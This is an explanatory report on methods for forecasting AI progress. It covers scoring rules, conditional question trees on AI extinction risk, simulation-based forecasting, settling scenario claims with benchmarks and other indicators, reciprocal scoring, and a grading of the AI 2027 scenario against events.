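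| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 or later | Log (bits) | Brier | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 5% | 50% | 40% | 5% | −1.00 | 0.415 | 0.208 |
| Hugo | 5% | 50% | 5% | 40% | −1.00 | 0.415 | 0.365 |
| Ines | 10% | 50% | 20% | 20% | −1.00 | 0.340 | 0.210 |

The log score is the same for all three, because each gave 2028 a 50% chance. Ines gets the best Brier score because she spread the rest of her probability more evenly, while Grace and Hugo tie. Only the ranked score takes into account that Grace put most of her remaining probability one year from 2028 and Hugo put most of his further away.

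In a tree, the Brier score depends partly on how a forecaster spreads probability among branches that events never reached. Elena gave a 40% chance to AI not taking over programming, and that side of the tree has four end points. Dividing the 40% evenly among them adds 0.04 to her penalty, while putting it all on one adds 0.16. Events never reached that side of the tree, so nobody can say which division was better. The rule is still proper, but part of the difference between two forecasters' scores may come from these untested branches. The log score avoids this problem and can be broken down by node, so it is the better choice for diagnosing a tree, although it gives an infinite penalty if something assigned zero probability happens.

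Ranked scoring suits dates and quantities. It needs an order that everyone accepts, and the branches of many trees don't have one. For example, a future in which governments nationalize AI does not lie between one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down.

### Which nodes are worth asking about?

A tree can have far more nodes than anyone can forecast carefully, so its author has to choose which ones to include. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for choosing them. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied it in *Conditional Trees* to the question of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as AI reducing the population to below 5,000.

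The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability most. The interviewee picked the best event and gave a new probability of extinction, supposing that event had happened. They repeated the exercise for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. A question-writing team, which included the interviewers, turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions.

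Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question. The researchers used these judgments, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to cut the list, and then asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts answered a random selection of the same questions.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, the improvement in log score that a person expects on the main question from learning the answer to another. Write U for extinction and c for the event in the smaller question. The formula is

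value = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U)),

where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log-score loss from stating b when the right probability is a. The most anyone could gain is the value of learning the answer to the main question itself, so the researchers report each value as a percentage of that maximum.

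One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, housing or jobs. The forecaster's estimate of extinction would rise to 10% if this happened and, to be consistent, would have to fall to about 0.05% if it did not. The forecaster would gain 0.53 bits of information about extinction in the first case and 0.0002 bits in the second, or 0.0029 bits on average. That average is 25% of the maximum possible, 0.0114 bits. An event with a 50% chance that moved the same estimate to 0.15% or 0.05% would provide less than 2% of the maximum.

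By this measure, the interviews produced better questions than the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. For questions settling by 2030, the superforecasters' average value was nine times as high for the interview questions as for the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For later questions it was eleven times as high, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some advantage for the interview questions was to be expected, because platforms choose questions for general interest and don't try to maximize this measure.

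The ranking of individual questions is much less secure. The question about people losing access to basic services ranked first among those for 2030, with an average of 3.55% of the maximum, but nearly all of that came from the one person with the 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. The two groups also found different questions informative. For the experts, whose average probability of extinction was 17%, the most informative question was whether, in 2070, the world would still lack a highly capable AI with good evidence that its aims were safe. That question averaged 15% of the maximum for them and 0.4% for the superforecasters, whose average probability of extinction was 0.25%.

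Seven of the superforecasters then filled in a full tree. They took four of the top questions and estimated the probability of each of the sixteen combinations of answers, and the chance of extinction in each. Their average estimate of extinction had risen to 0.94%, mainly because one person had gone from 1% to 4.2%. It would rise about elevenfold if all four events happened and fall to about a third of its value if none did.

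Value of information measures how much people expect to change their minds, but it doesn't measure whether that change would be justified. Someone with a mistaken picture of how AI could cause a catastrophe will give high values to the wrong warning signs. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, and many of their forecasters at first gave answers that broke the consistency rule. After the 2030 questions are settled, the researchers can run a better test by asking the same people for new estimates and checking whether their estimates changed as predicted.

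### WorldFork

AI systems can generate a much larger tree than an interviewer can. WorldFork, a 2026 design, starts from a short public description of an event and a question about how it will turn out. According to WorldFork's *Runtime Walkthrough*, the software sets up the main actors and groups, then moves the simulated world forward in steps. At each step, language models choose what the actors do, and a reviewing model can split the timeline in two.

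Each timeline has a path mass, which is its share of the total probability. A separate endpoint ledger records whether the event in question has happened in that timeline, as yes, no or unresolved. WorldFork distinguishes timelines that are unresolved because the simulation ran out of steps.

WorldFork calculates the final probability by adding up the path mass. According to its *Reporting* page, the software gives priority to a direct ruling on the original question. Without one, it uses the endpoint records and splits unresolved mass evenly between yes and no. If 50% of the mass ends in yes, 20% ends in no and 30% is unresolved, the forecast is 50% + 15% = 65%.

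Splitting the unresolved mass evenly between yes and no is reasonable when nothing more is known, but it distorts forecasts of rare events. If 3% of the mass ends in yes, 57% in no and 40% is unresolved, the forecast is 23%, even though yes accounts for only 5% of the resolved mass. Dividing the unresolved mass in the same proportion as the rest would give 5%, but this is also biased, because slow developments are the most likely to be unfinished when the steps run out. Reporting the unresolved mass separately, as WorldFork does, at least lets readers see how much the forecast depends on this choice.

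Wen and Gui, in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, tested the system on 24 past events, masking the descriptions to make the language models less likely to recognize the events. Branching improved the Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214 and the log score, reported with the sign reversed so that lower is better, from 0.725 to 0.581. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25 and 0.693, so the system did worse than that baseline without branches and somewhat better with them. Averaging the branching forecast with a direct forecast from a language model gave a Brier score of 0.205.

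*WorldFork*, a companion paper by Wen and Gui, adds that branching did better on 17 of the 24 events. If branching made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. The confidence interval for the improvement includes zero, the researchers tried several comparisons, and masking may not have stopped the models from recalling what happened. They call the results pilot evidence. Branching may also have helped simply because an average over many timelines usually gives a less extreme forecast than one timeline does. That alone would improve the score of a forecaster who was doing worse than chance.

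The stronger argument for the design is that it leaves a record a reviewer can use to find out why a forecast failed, which a single probability from a language model does not. The reviewer can check whether the software never generated the right branch, gave it too little probability, or misread how it ended.

### How good are AI systems at conditional forecasts?

By November 2026, the best AI forecasters matched or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions but were weaker on conditional ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse, in a way that suggested they did not fully grasp the task. The experts he consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions but expected it to improve gradually.

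Simulated worlds offer a more exact test, because researchers can rerun them from the same starting point, visit every branch, and change one thing to see what it causes. In a June 2026 pilot, Lee and colleagues started from saved games of Freeciv, in which civilizations compete for territory and technology, and changed one civilization's government or gave it extra gold. For each of the nine models tested, the average forecast was closer to the outcome when the model was told about the change.

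A larger study from November, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), covered 24 models. The researchers replayed each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from the same turn, which gave them a close estimate of the true probability of each event. They could therefore measure error as the squared difference between a model's forecast and that probability, so the score didn't depend on the luck of a single outcome. Each model made a forecast, learned one fact about the future, and forecast again.

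When the revealed fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. On average, they were worse on the 56 questions where the fact concerned the same series of figures as the question, and slightly better on the other 344. No model beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games. This is partly because the models were weak at ordinary forecasting. On Freeciv questions without conditions, no model beat the corresponding baseline either, except on questions about rare events, where nine models did.

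The models did much better in a simulated epidemic, where the condition was a vaccination campaign reaching 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the campaign, and their average error was about a quarter of the baseline's. The effect of a vaccine follows from a few well-known equations, while a fact about a strategy game can affect the outcome in dozens of ways. Forecasts about AI policy are probably more like forecasts about the game. Both tests may understate what current systems can do, because Lee and colleagues used the models' lowest reasoning settings where they could choose, and gave the models only written summaries of each world, although the true probabilities depended on its full state.

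## How is a story turned into questions that can be settled?

Scoring a forecast requires questions with definite answers, and scenarios rarely contain them. A reader can follow a sentence like "AI now does most of the coding" without knowing which coding the author means or who checked, but a grader needs to know both. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms word their questions carefully, and they still have to cancel some and settle disputes over others.

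### One sentence, step by step

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of 339 experts about AI every month. For the first survey, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute wrote short scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI "can handle roughly half of all freelance software-engineering jobs" that would have taken an experienced person about eight hours in 2025.

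To turn this sentence into a question, the writer first has to work out exactly what it means. The sentence is about what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. The institute also told panelists to count an ability only if the AI costs no more than a 2025 professional's pay for the same working time and is about as reliable as professionals.

The next step is to choose something observable, and the closest match to the claim is a test on real jobs. An evaluator could collect 200 jobs that freelancers finished in 2025 in six to ten hours each, and keep them private so that developers can't train on them. The AI would get the client's original instructions, and reviewers who didn't know whether a person or the AI had done the work would decide whether it was acceptable. A standard coding benchmark would be easy to look up, but its tidy problems differ from a paying client's instructions.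 The share of freelance jobs that clients give to AI would be a poor choice, because clients may distrust a system that could do the work.

The question also needs to name an organization to run the test and a backup in case it can't. If neither runs it, the question should be voided, because settling it as "no" would credit skeptics with a correct forecast just because nobody funded the test.

"Roughly half" has to become a number, and the rules must specify that the measured success rate settles the question, because an AI whose true rate is 50% could easily score anywhere from 43% to 57% on 200 jobs. The scenario describes the end of 2030, so the test should cover systems available by then, with a later deadline for publishing the results.

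Finally, the writer has to decide what would count against the scenario. A result of 20% would, but so would a result of 95%, because in the moderate scenario AI can already do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. A yes-or-no question about reaching 50% would therefore count in the slow scenario's favor even if progress had been far faster. It is better to ask for the percentage itself and score the forecasters' quantiles:

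*What percentage of the 200 jobs will the best AI system available on December 31, 2030 complete to the reviewers' satisfaction, for no more than a 2025 freelancer's pay, in a test whose results the named evaluator publishes by June 30, 2031?*

This question is narrower than the original sentence. If the sample contains too many simple websites, the AI could do well on the test without being able to do half of all freelance jobs. Asking several questions about the same claim, each with a different source, makes it less likely that one unrepresentative sample determines the result.

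Even a carefully worded question can still require judgment to settle. Another of the institute's questions is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. If mathematicians report an AI-assisted solution, five specialists will decide whether the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

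### Choosing what to ask

A long scenario has hundreds of sentences, and few of them are worth this much effort. RAND and Metaculus have published a procedure for choosing which ones to turn into questions, called integrated strategic forecasting. A team first agrees on the topic and on who will use the results, then writes scenarios in the usual way. It breaks each scenario into drivers, the forces that push events toward one future or another, and then into subdrivers and signals. A signal is something people could observe. For the sentence about freelance jobs, the driver might be how well AI works without supervision, the subdriver might be how reliable it is over a full day's work, and the signal might be its pass rate in a test like the one above.

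The team turns the signals into forecasting questions and keeps those with the highest value of information, the measure that McCaslin and colleagues used to rank questions about extinction. A map shows which driver each question belongs to. As forecasts change, the team updates the scenarios with the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons. If a question's outcome contradicts one of the scenarios' assumptions, the team reconsiders the breakdown. It then briefs the decision-makers and starts again.

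RAND and Metaculus call the approach exploratory. It gives a team a record of why it asked each question, but the team still has to judge which signals distinguish the scenarios. A signal that is equally likely in every scenario, such as a new model setting a record on some benchmark, can't show which one is coming true.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make governments reconsider any plan that assumes advanced AI is far off. One is AI completing several-week software projects without human help. The other is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Both need more precise definitions before anyone can judge whether they have happened. The software test could require a single impressive project or success on most projects in a sample. The research test could count tasks or hours. If AI took over 60% of researchers' tasks, but only quick ones that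 had filled 20% of their hours, it would pass the 50% threshold by tasks but not by hours.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating such thresholds as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Using a threshold to trigger a review avoids much of this difficulty, because the reviewers can decide what the milestone means but can't delay the discussion until everyone agrees that something important has happened.

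### What the common indicators measure

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right. It stops being informative once the leading models get nearly everything right, which is called saturation. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and its GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s. A forecast that scores would reach 85% would have been settled quickly, but the benchmark could measure little progress after that.

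A high benchmark score can also come from something other than the ability being tested. The problems may have leaked into the model's training data. In one study that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers hid an answer option from MMLU questions, and GPT-4 correctly supplied the missing text 57% of the time. Developers can also choose favorable test conditions. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report.

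A settlement rule should name the tester, the version of the benchmark and the version of the model. The institute's question about FrontierMath, a collection of hard, unpublished mathematics problems, specifies most of these details. It uses scores from Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, and excludes a harder tier that Epoch was adding at the time. If the problems change, the institute will pay for a test on the April 2025 version. If Epoch stops reporting scores because models have passed 90%, at least three outside experts will help decide the result. The institute can also adjust or reject a score if leaked problems inflated it, which is sensible but leaves room for dispute.

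An AI's **time horizon** is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It is easier to interpret than a benchmark percentage and has no upper limit. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Researchers can measure a long horizon only with long tasks. People have to complete the tasks to establish how long they take, and a month-long project is expensive to repeat and hard to grade. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks available, researchers have to extrapolate. In a simplified example, suppose the success rate on tasks of length L is H/(H + L), where H is the 50% time horizon. If the longest tasks in the test take 16 hours and the model completes eight out of ten, its estimated horizon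 is 64 hours, four times as long as anything in the test. With nine successes, the estimate would be 144 hours. The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If success falls more steeply with length, as 1/(1 + (L/H)²), eight successes out of ten imply a horizon of only 32 hours.

The success rate matters just as much. With the first formula, a model with a 64-hour horizon at 50% success has a 16-hour horizon at 80%. If a scenario gives a time horizon without a success rate, its forecast could be exactly right at one of these rates and off by a factor of four at the other.

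The easiest way to measure uplift, the speedup from AI assistance, is to ask the people doing the work, but they can be badly wrong. In a randomized trial by METR, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The measured uplift was therefore about 0.8 and the reported uplift about 1.2. Those tools are now far out of date, so the trial is poor evidence about uplift today, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

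Controlled trials take months while the tools keep changing, and their results depend on the tasks. In another experiment, GPT-4 improved the work of Boston Consulting Group consultants on tasks within its abilities but made their work substantially worse on tasks outside them. A trial of one activity can also overstate the effect on the whole job. If coding takes 40% of a research project and AI doubles its speed, the project takes 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 of the original time, so an uplift of 2 in coding gives an overall uplift of only 1.25. The companies that build AI hold the best records of how it affects AI research.

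**Revenue** shows what customers will pay for, which is harder to fake than a benchmark score. However, it depends on prices, marketing and competition as well as the AI's capability, and a company can keep its best model for internal use. The definition of revenue also matters when sales are growing fast. If a company takes in $1 billion in January and its monthly revenue grows by 10% every month, its revenue for the calendar year is $21 billion, but its "annualized" revenue in December (that month's revenue times twelve) is $34 billion. A prediction that the company would reach $30 billion that year is therefore correct only if it meant annualized revenue.

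**Training compute** is the number of calculations that go into building a model. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power among the most robust signals about AI, although more computing power doesn't guarantee a more capable model. Developers often don't disclose the figure, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, their speed, the length of the training run and the share of the chips' capacity that the run used. For example, if 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second ran for 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% of capacity, the total would be between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 5.2 × 10²⁶. That range is too wide to settle whether the total passed a threshold of 3 × 10²⁶. The rule for settling the question must also specify whether to count failed runs and the computing power used to generate training data.

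### Settlement by vote

Some claims are too broad for any of these indicators to settle. Each of the institute's three scenarios for 2030 covers research, software, writing, music, cars and robots. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the moderate one it is an effective collaborator. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people, for example by writing a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compressing years of research into days, weeks or months. Progress could be rapid in mathematics and slow in household robotics, and no formula can determine which scenario that mix would most resemble.

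To settle the question, the institute will ask its panel of experts, or a similar one, in December 2030 which scenario best matches AI's abilities at that point. In the 2025 survey, panelists predicted what percentage of that panel would choose each scenario. On average, they predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

Panelists had predicted a share of the vote, but the institute's report, released on November 10, 2025, presented the first figure as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard illustrated the difference with an election forecast. A prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Bouchard also gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists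 in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The answer will almost certainly be close to 0% or 100%, however likely an eruption is.

An expert's forecast of the vote share is weak evidence of how likely they think rapid progress is. For example, a few hypothetical experts could all expect 23% of the vote to go to "rapid" while each giving a different probability of rapid progress.

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Vote for "rapid" if it happens | Vote for "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected vote |
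|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Kira | 10% | 77% | 17% | 23% |
| Liam | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Kira's figure, for example, is 0.10 × 77% + 0.90 × 17%. Only Jonas's expected vote equals his probability, because he expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. But he should answer 23% only if the institute grades the squared difference between the prediction and the result. If it graded the plain difference, he should answer 0%, since he thinks there is a 77% chance that nobody will vote for "rapid".

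One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the figures as probabilities, telling Bouchard that the judgment of a well-chosen group can stand in for the truth. A second critic, who writes as titotal, then explained the error in detail and persuaded the institute. By December 2, 2025, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

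The correction fixed the description, but the answers themselves were still unreliable. The question came with several pages of scenarios, and some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead of predicting the vote. One superforecaster who took part later said he had made this mistake. The average therefore mixes answers to different questions, in unknown proportions. The institute could have avoided most of this confusion by asking how likely "rapid" was to get the most votes. That question asks for a probability and can still be settled. The institute could also have asked panelists separately for their own view, without scoring it.

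Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress, such as robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that no option described a future in which AI barely improves. Panelists might then treat the slow scenario as a minimum. The report's author replied that "best matching" covers any slower future, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Only a comparison with differently worded versions could show how much the options influenced the answers, but how a question is asked can change the answers greatly. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples of other unlikely events.

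### Reciprocal scoring

A forecast about a vote in 2030 can be checked within a few years, but nobody can reward a forecaster today for being right about 2100. The usual incentives also fail for catastrophes. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that forecasters who expect payment only after the outcome is known do best to report a probability of zero, because they won't collect anything if the catastrophe happens.

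One response is to score the forecast now against a substitute for the outcome. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome in the Brier score with an estimate of the event's probability, which they call a proxy. Their example of a suitable question, then thirteen years away, was whether people would have traveled to Mars by 2030. If a forecaster states y, and expects the proxy to have an average of m and a variance of v, the expected penalty is

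(y − m)² + v.

The forecaster's best choice is y = m. This equals their real belief only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning its average equals the true probability.

Witkowski and colleagues tested the idea on 98 geopolitical questions from a forecasting tournament with 426 participants. Their proxy for the real outcome was the participants' average forecast, moved toward 0% or 100% because averages tend to be too cautious. For example, an average of 70% became 84%. Scores against this proxy predicted people's accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores against the real outcomes did.

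Reciprocal scoring applies the same idea to groups of skilled forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021) divide people with strong track records into separate teams and pay each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*) recommend the method for long-range scenarios and for judging explanations and ways of reducing risk.

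The main evidence comes from an online trial in which 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. Karger and colleagues told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, and another that the prizes would go to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the people predicting the superforecasters had almost the same median error as the people predicting the outcomes (p = 0.40), and a clearly lower one than the third group (p = 0.001). On a measure that used all their quantiles, they did slightly worse than the people predicting the outcomes (p = 0.03).

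Lehmann notes that this test had a weakness: the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on what actually happened. This tied their forecasts to reality in a way that isn't possible for forecasts about 2100. The trial also had one group predict the forecasts of a much more skilled group, rather than having two equal teams predict each other's. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for scoring answers that nobody can check and found the evidence for them limited and generally weak. In an experiment with a related scheme, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and they were less truthful than people who received a flat fee.

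Even without cheating, reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for sharing the group's mistakes. Someone who believes a risk is 20% but expects the other team to say 3% gets the best expected score by saying 3%. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an important fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large team is therefore more likely to find obscure facts, but its size doesn't help if everyone relies on the same mistaken assumption, because their errors are then not independent.

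A second study by Karger and colleagues shows that agreement between forecasters doesn't mean they are close to the truth. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But the median forecast for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the real number was just under 379,000. This was not a terrible forecast, since the teams had given roughly a 25% chance to a number that high. In an anonymous survey afterward, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their real beliefs.

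For the largest questions about AI, the result also depends on who is in the reference group. McCaslin and colleagues' experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 17% on average, and their superforecasters at 0.25%. If members of each group were paid for matching the other group's estimate, the experts would have to lower theirs by a factor of almost seventy, and the superforecasters would have to raise theirs by as much. Both could earn excellent scores without having learned anything about the risk.

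## How well has the AI 2027 scenario matched events so far?

The AI Futures Project has graded its *AI 2027* scenario twice. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised the estimate to 70–90%. By these estimates, events are roughly following the scenario, but more slowly. The size of the lag depends on which predictions the graders count and how they average them.

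### Working out a pace multiplier

The pace multiplier for an indicator is the time the scenario took to reach the value now observed, divided by the time the world took to reach it. Both times are measured from April 2025, when the scenario was published. The multiplier also equals the real rate of progress divided by the scenario's rate, because both are measured over the same change in the indicator.

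OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out on April 3, 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reached valuations of $500 billion that June. OpenAI reached that figure in October. Counting in whole months, the rise took two months in the scenario and six in reality, a multiplier of 0.33 on the scenario's speed. Lifland has given the group's own figure as 0.44. The choice of days could account for the whole difference. June fell 59 to 88 days after publication and October 181 to 211 days after, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.49. That whole range is below half the scenario's speed, but dates given only by month are too coarse to support a second decimal place.

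A private company's valuation also moves in jumps, when investors agree on a new price. A few months after the February grading, Lifland thought valuations were about on trend, because they had come close to the $1 trillion the scenario gave for April 2026. Valuation is a poor guide to the pace of anything else because it can go from less than half the scenario's speed to full speed within months.

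### The February 2026 grading

The first grading used evidence up to the end of 2025.

| Indicator | In the scenario | In the world | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Surprisingly slow |
| Time horizon for coding at 80% success | Two different curves | Growth measured by METR | 0.66 or 1.04 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
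| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Well behind |
| Uplift in AI software research | Rising from an estimated starting level | By the end of 2025, about the level assumed for the start | Behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth, including much larger training runs | Rapid growth, but probably no much larger training run | Mostly on pace |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% at the start of the story to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey about AI in 2025 also overestimated progress. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%.

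The scenario's grade on time horizons depends on which curve the grader treats as the prediction. METR's measurements rose at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in a graph that the AI Futures Project had shared, but that graph contained an error. The group's April 2025 model produced many trajectories, and the measurements rose at 1.04 times the pace of a central one among those in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The group says its newer model would have given a figure between the two. The 0.66 figure is the right grade for what readers were shown, but 1.04 is more useful for judging the model's assumptions, even though it comes from a comparison with only one of many trajectories.

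The same difficulty will affect the next grading. At AI 2027's speed, time horizons reach about three weeks of work (roughly 120 hours) by the end of 2026 in the old model, but about a year of work (roughly 2,000 hours) in a trajectory that the group built by hand in its newer model. If the real figure were 500 hours, AI would be far ahead of the first curve and far behind the second.

The scenario's clearest success was its revenue forecast, which was slightly too low. The survey respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Some readers of the AI Futures Project's August post distrusted revenue as a measure of capability, because a company can sell more output from its existing models without getting closer to an AI that works without human programmers.

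The group was least sure about training runs. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain's late-2025 model, Agent-1, takes 4 × 10²⁷ calculations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4. The group's best guess was that no company had yet done a run substantially larger than the one behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but companies reveal so little about training that the group could not rule one out.

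The group judged that most of the scenario's descriptive claims matched events well. AI 2027 opens with personal assistants that can order a burrito but struggle to attract users. In July 2025, OpenAI advertised its ChatGPT agent by having it book a trip, but few people adopted the agent. The scenario also describes coding agents beginning to transform programming out of public view. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was generating revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million.

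The scenario's clearest descriptive error was the size of the leading company's advantage. Its rivals are three to nine months behind in the scenario, but the AI Futures Project estimated the real lead at zero to two months. A reader of the project's post asked how anyone could grade this when the post didn't say which company was ahead. The same reader noted that OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company, seems to keep its best model to itself for months, whereas real companies were releasing new models about a month after they had them. One of the scenario's authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention this difference.

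Another reader asked how the claims about Agent-1 could be mostly correct if nothing like Agent-1 existed yet. On the group's April 2025 graph, Agent-1 seemed to need an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work, far beyond any model available in 2025. Grading sentence by sentence can miss this kind of gap, because a sentence such as "it's good at many things but great at helping with AI research" can fit a much weaker system than the one its author had in mind.

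### Fifteen predictions or a few categories?

The headline figure of 65% comes from averaging by category, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions are about computing power, which was mostly on pace.

Those seven compute predictions have 47% of the weight in a plain average. If their multipliers averaged 1.0, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 to give the overall mean of 0.75. If computing power were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four averaged 0.53, the result would be about 0.62. The compute average and the number of categories are invented, but the example shows how one set of grades can produce both headline results.

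The AI Futures Project prefers categories because most of its uncertainty about timelines concerns how capable a given amount of computing power will make an AI, and it can track capability directly. That is a good reason for forecasting dates. Someone grading the whole scenario might object that the compute predictions were as concrete as any others. Still, seven predictions that depend on the same construction boom don't count as seven separate successes, just as fifty questions about the pace of AI provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

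Even with the weights fixed, the overall figure depends on whether speeds or times are averaged. Suppose one indicator has a speed multiplier of 0.25 and another has 1.25. Their average is 0.75. But the first takes four times as long as predicted and the second 0.8 times as long, so on average they take 2.4 times as long, which corresponds to a multiplier of only 0.42. Averaging times gives a lower figure because it gives more influence to the slow indicators. When the indicators disagree this much, a single figure is more misleading than informative.

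### The starting point for uplift

Uplift received a multiplier of only 0.17 in February. A few months after the group published AI 2027, METR's trial found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. The group then lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the story, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start.

In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh, since uplift had grown significantly during the year. The arithmetic supports the complaint, because an early delay keeps the multiplier below 1 even if uplift then grows as fast as in the scenario. A multiplier of 0.17 after nine months means that uplift had reached the level the scenario reached after a month and a half, so it was seven and a half months late. If it then grew exactly as in the scenario,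 it would still be seven and a half months late after two years, and the multiplier would be 16.5/24, or 0.69.

For a milestone that the scenario reaches after 24 months, the two readings give dates about nine years apart. If the delay is fixed, the milestone arrives after 31.5 months, in late 2027. If events keep moving at 0.17 times the scenario's speed, it arrives after about 141 months, in 2037.

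A fixed delay is the better description if the group misjudged only the starting level, but the data on growth since then are poor. Anthropic's staff surveys reported that AI sped up coding by a factor of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. These figures are hard to compare because the first is a median for people selected from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. A newer METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

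In August the AI Futures Project agreed that the lower baseline reflects a real way in which the world is behind schedule. It also agreed that the lower baseline makes a multiplier a less natural way to express the delay.

### The August 2026 regrading

The rise from 65% to 70–90% is smaller than it looks, because the August range covers different choices of indicators and ways of averaging them, while February's headline figure used only the category averages. Also including the averages of individual predictions would have given a February range of 58% to 84%.

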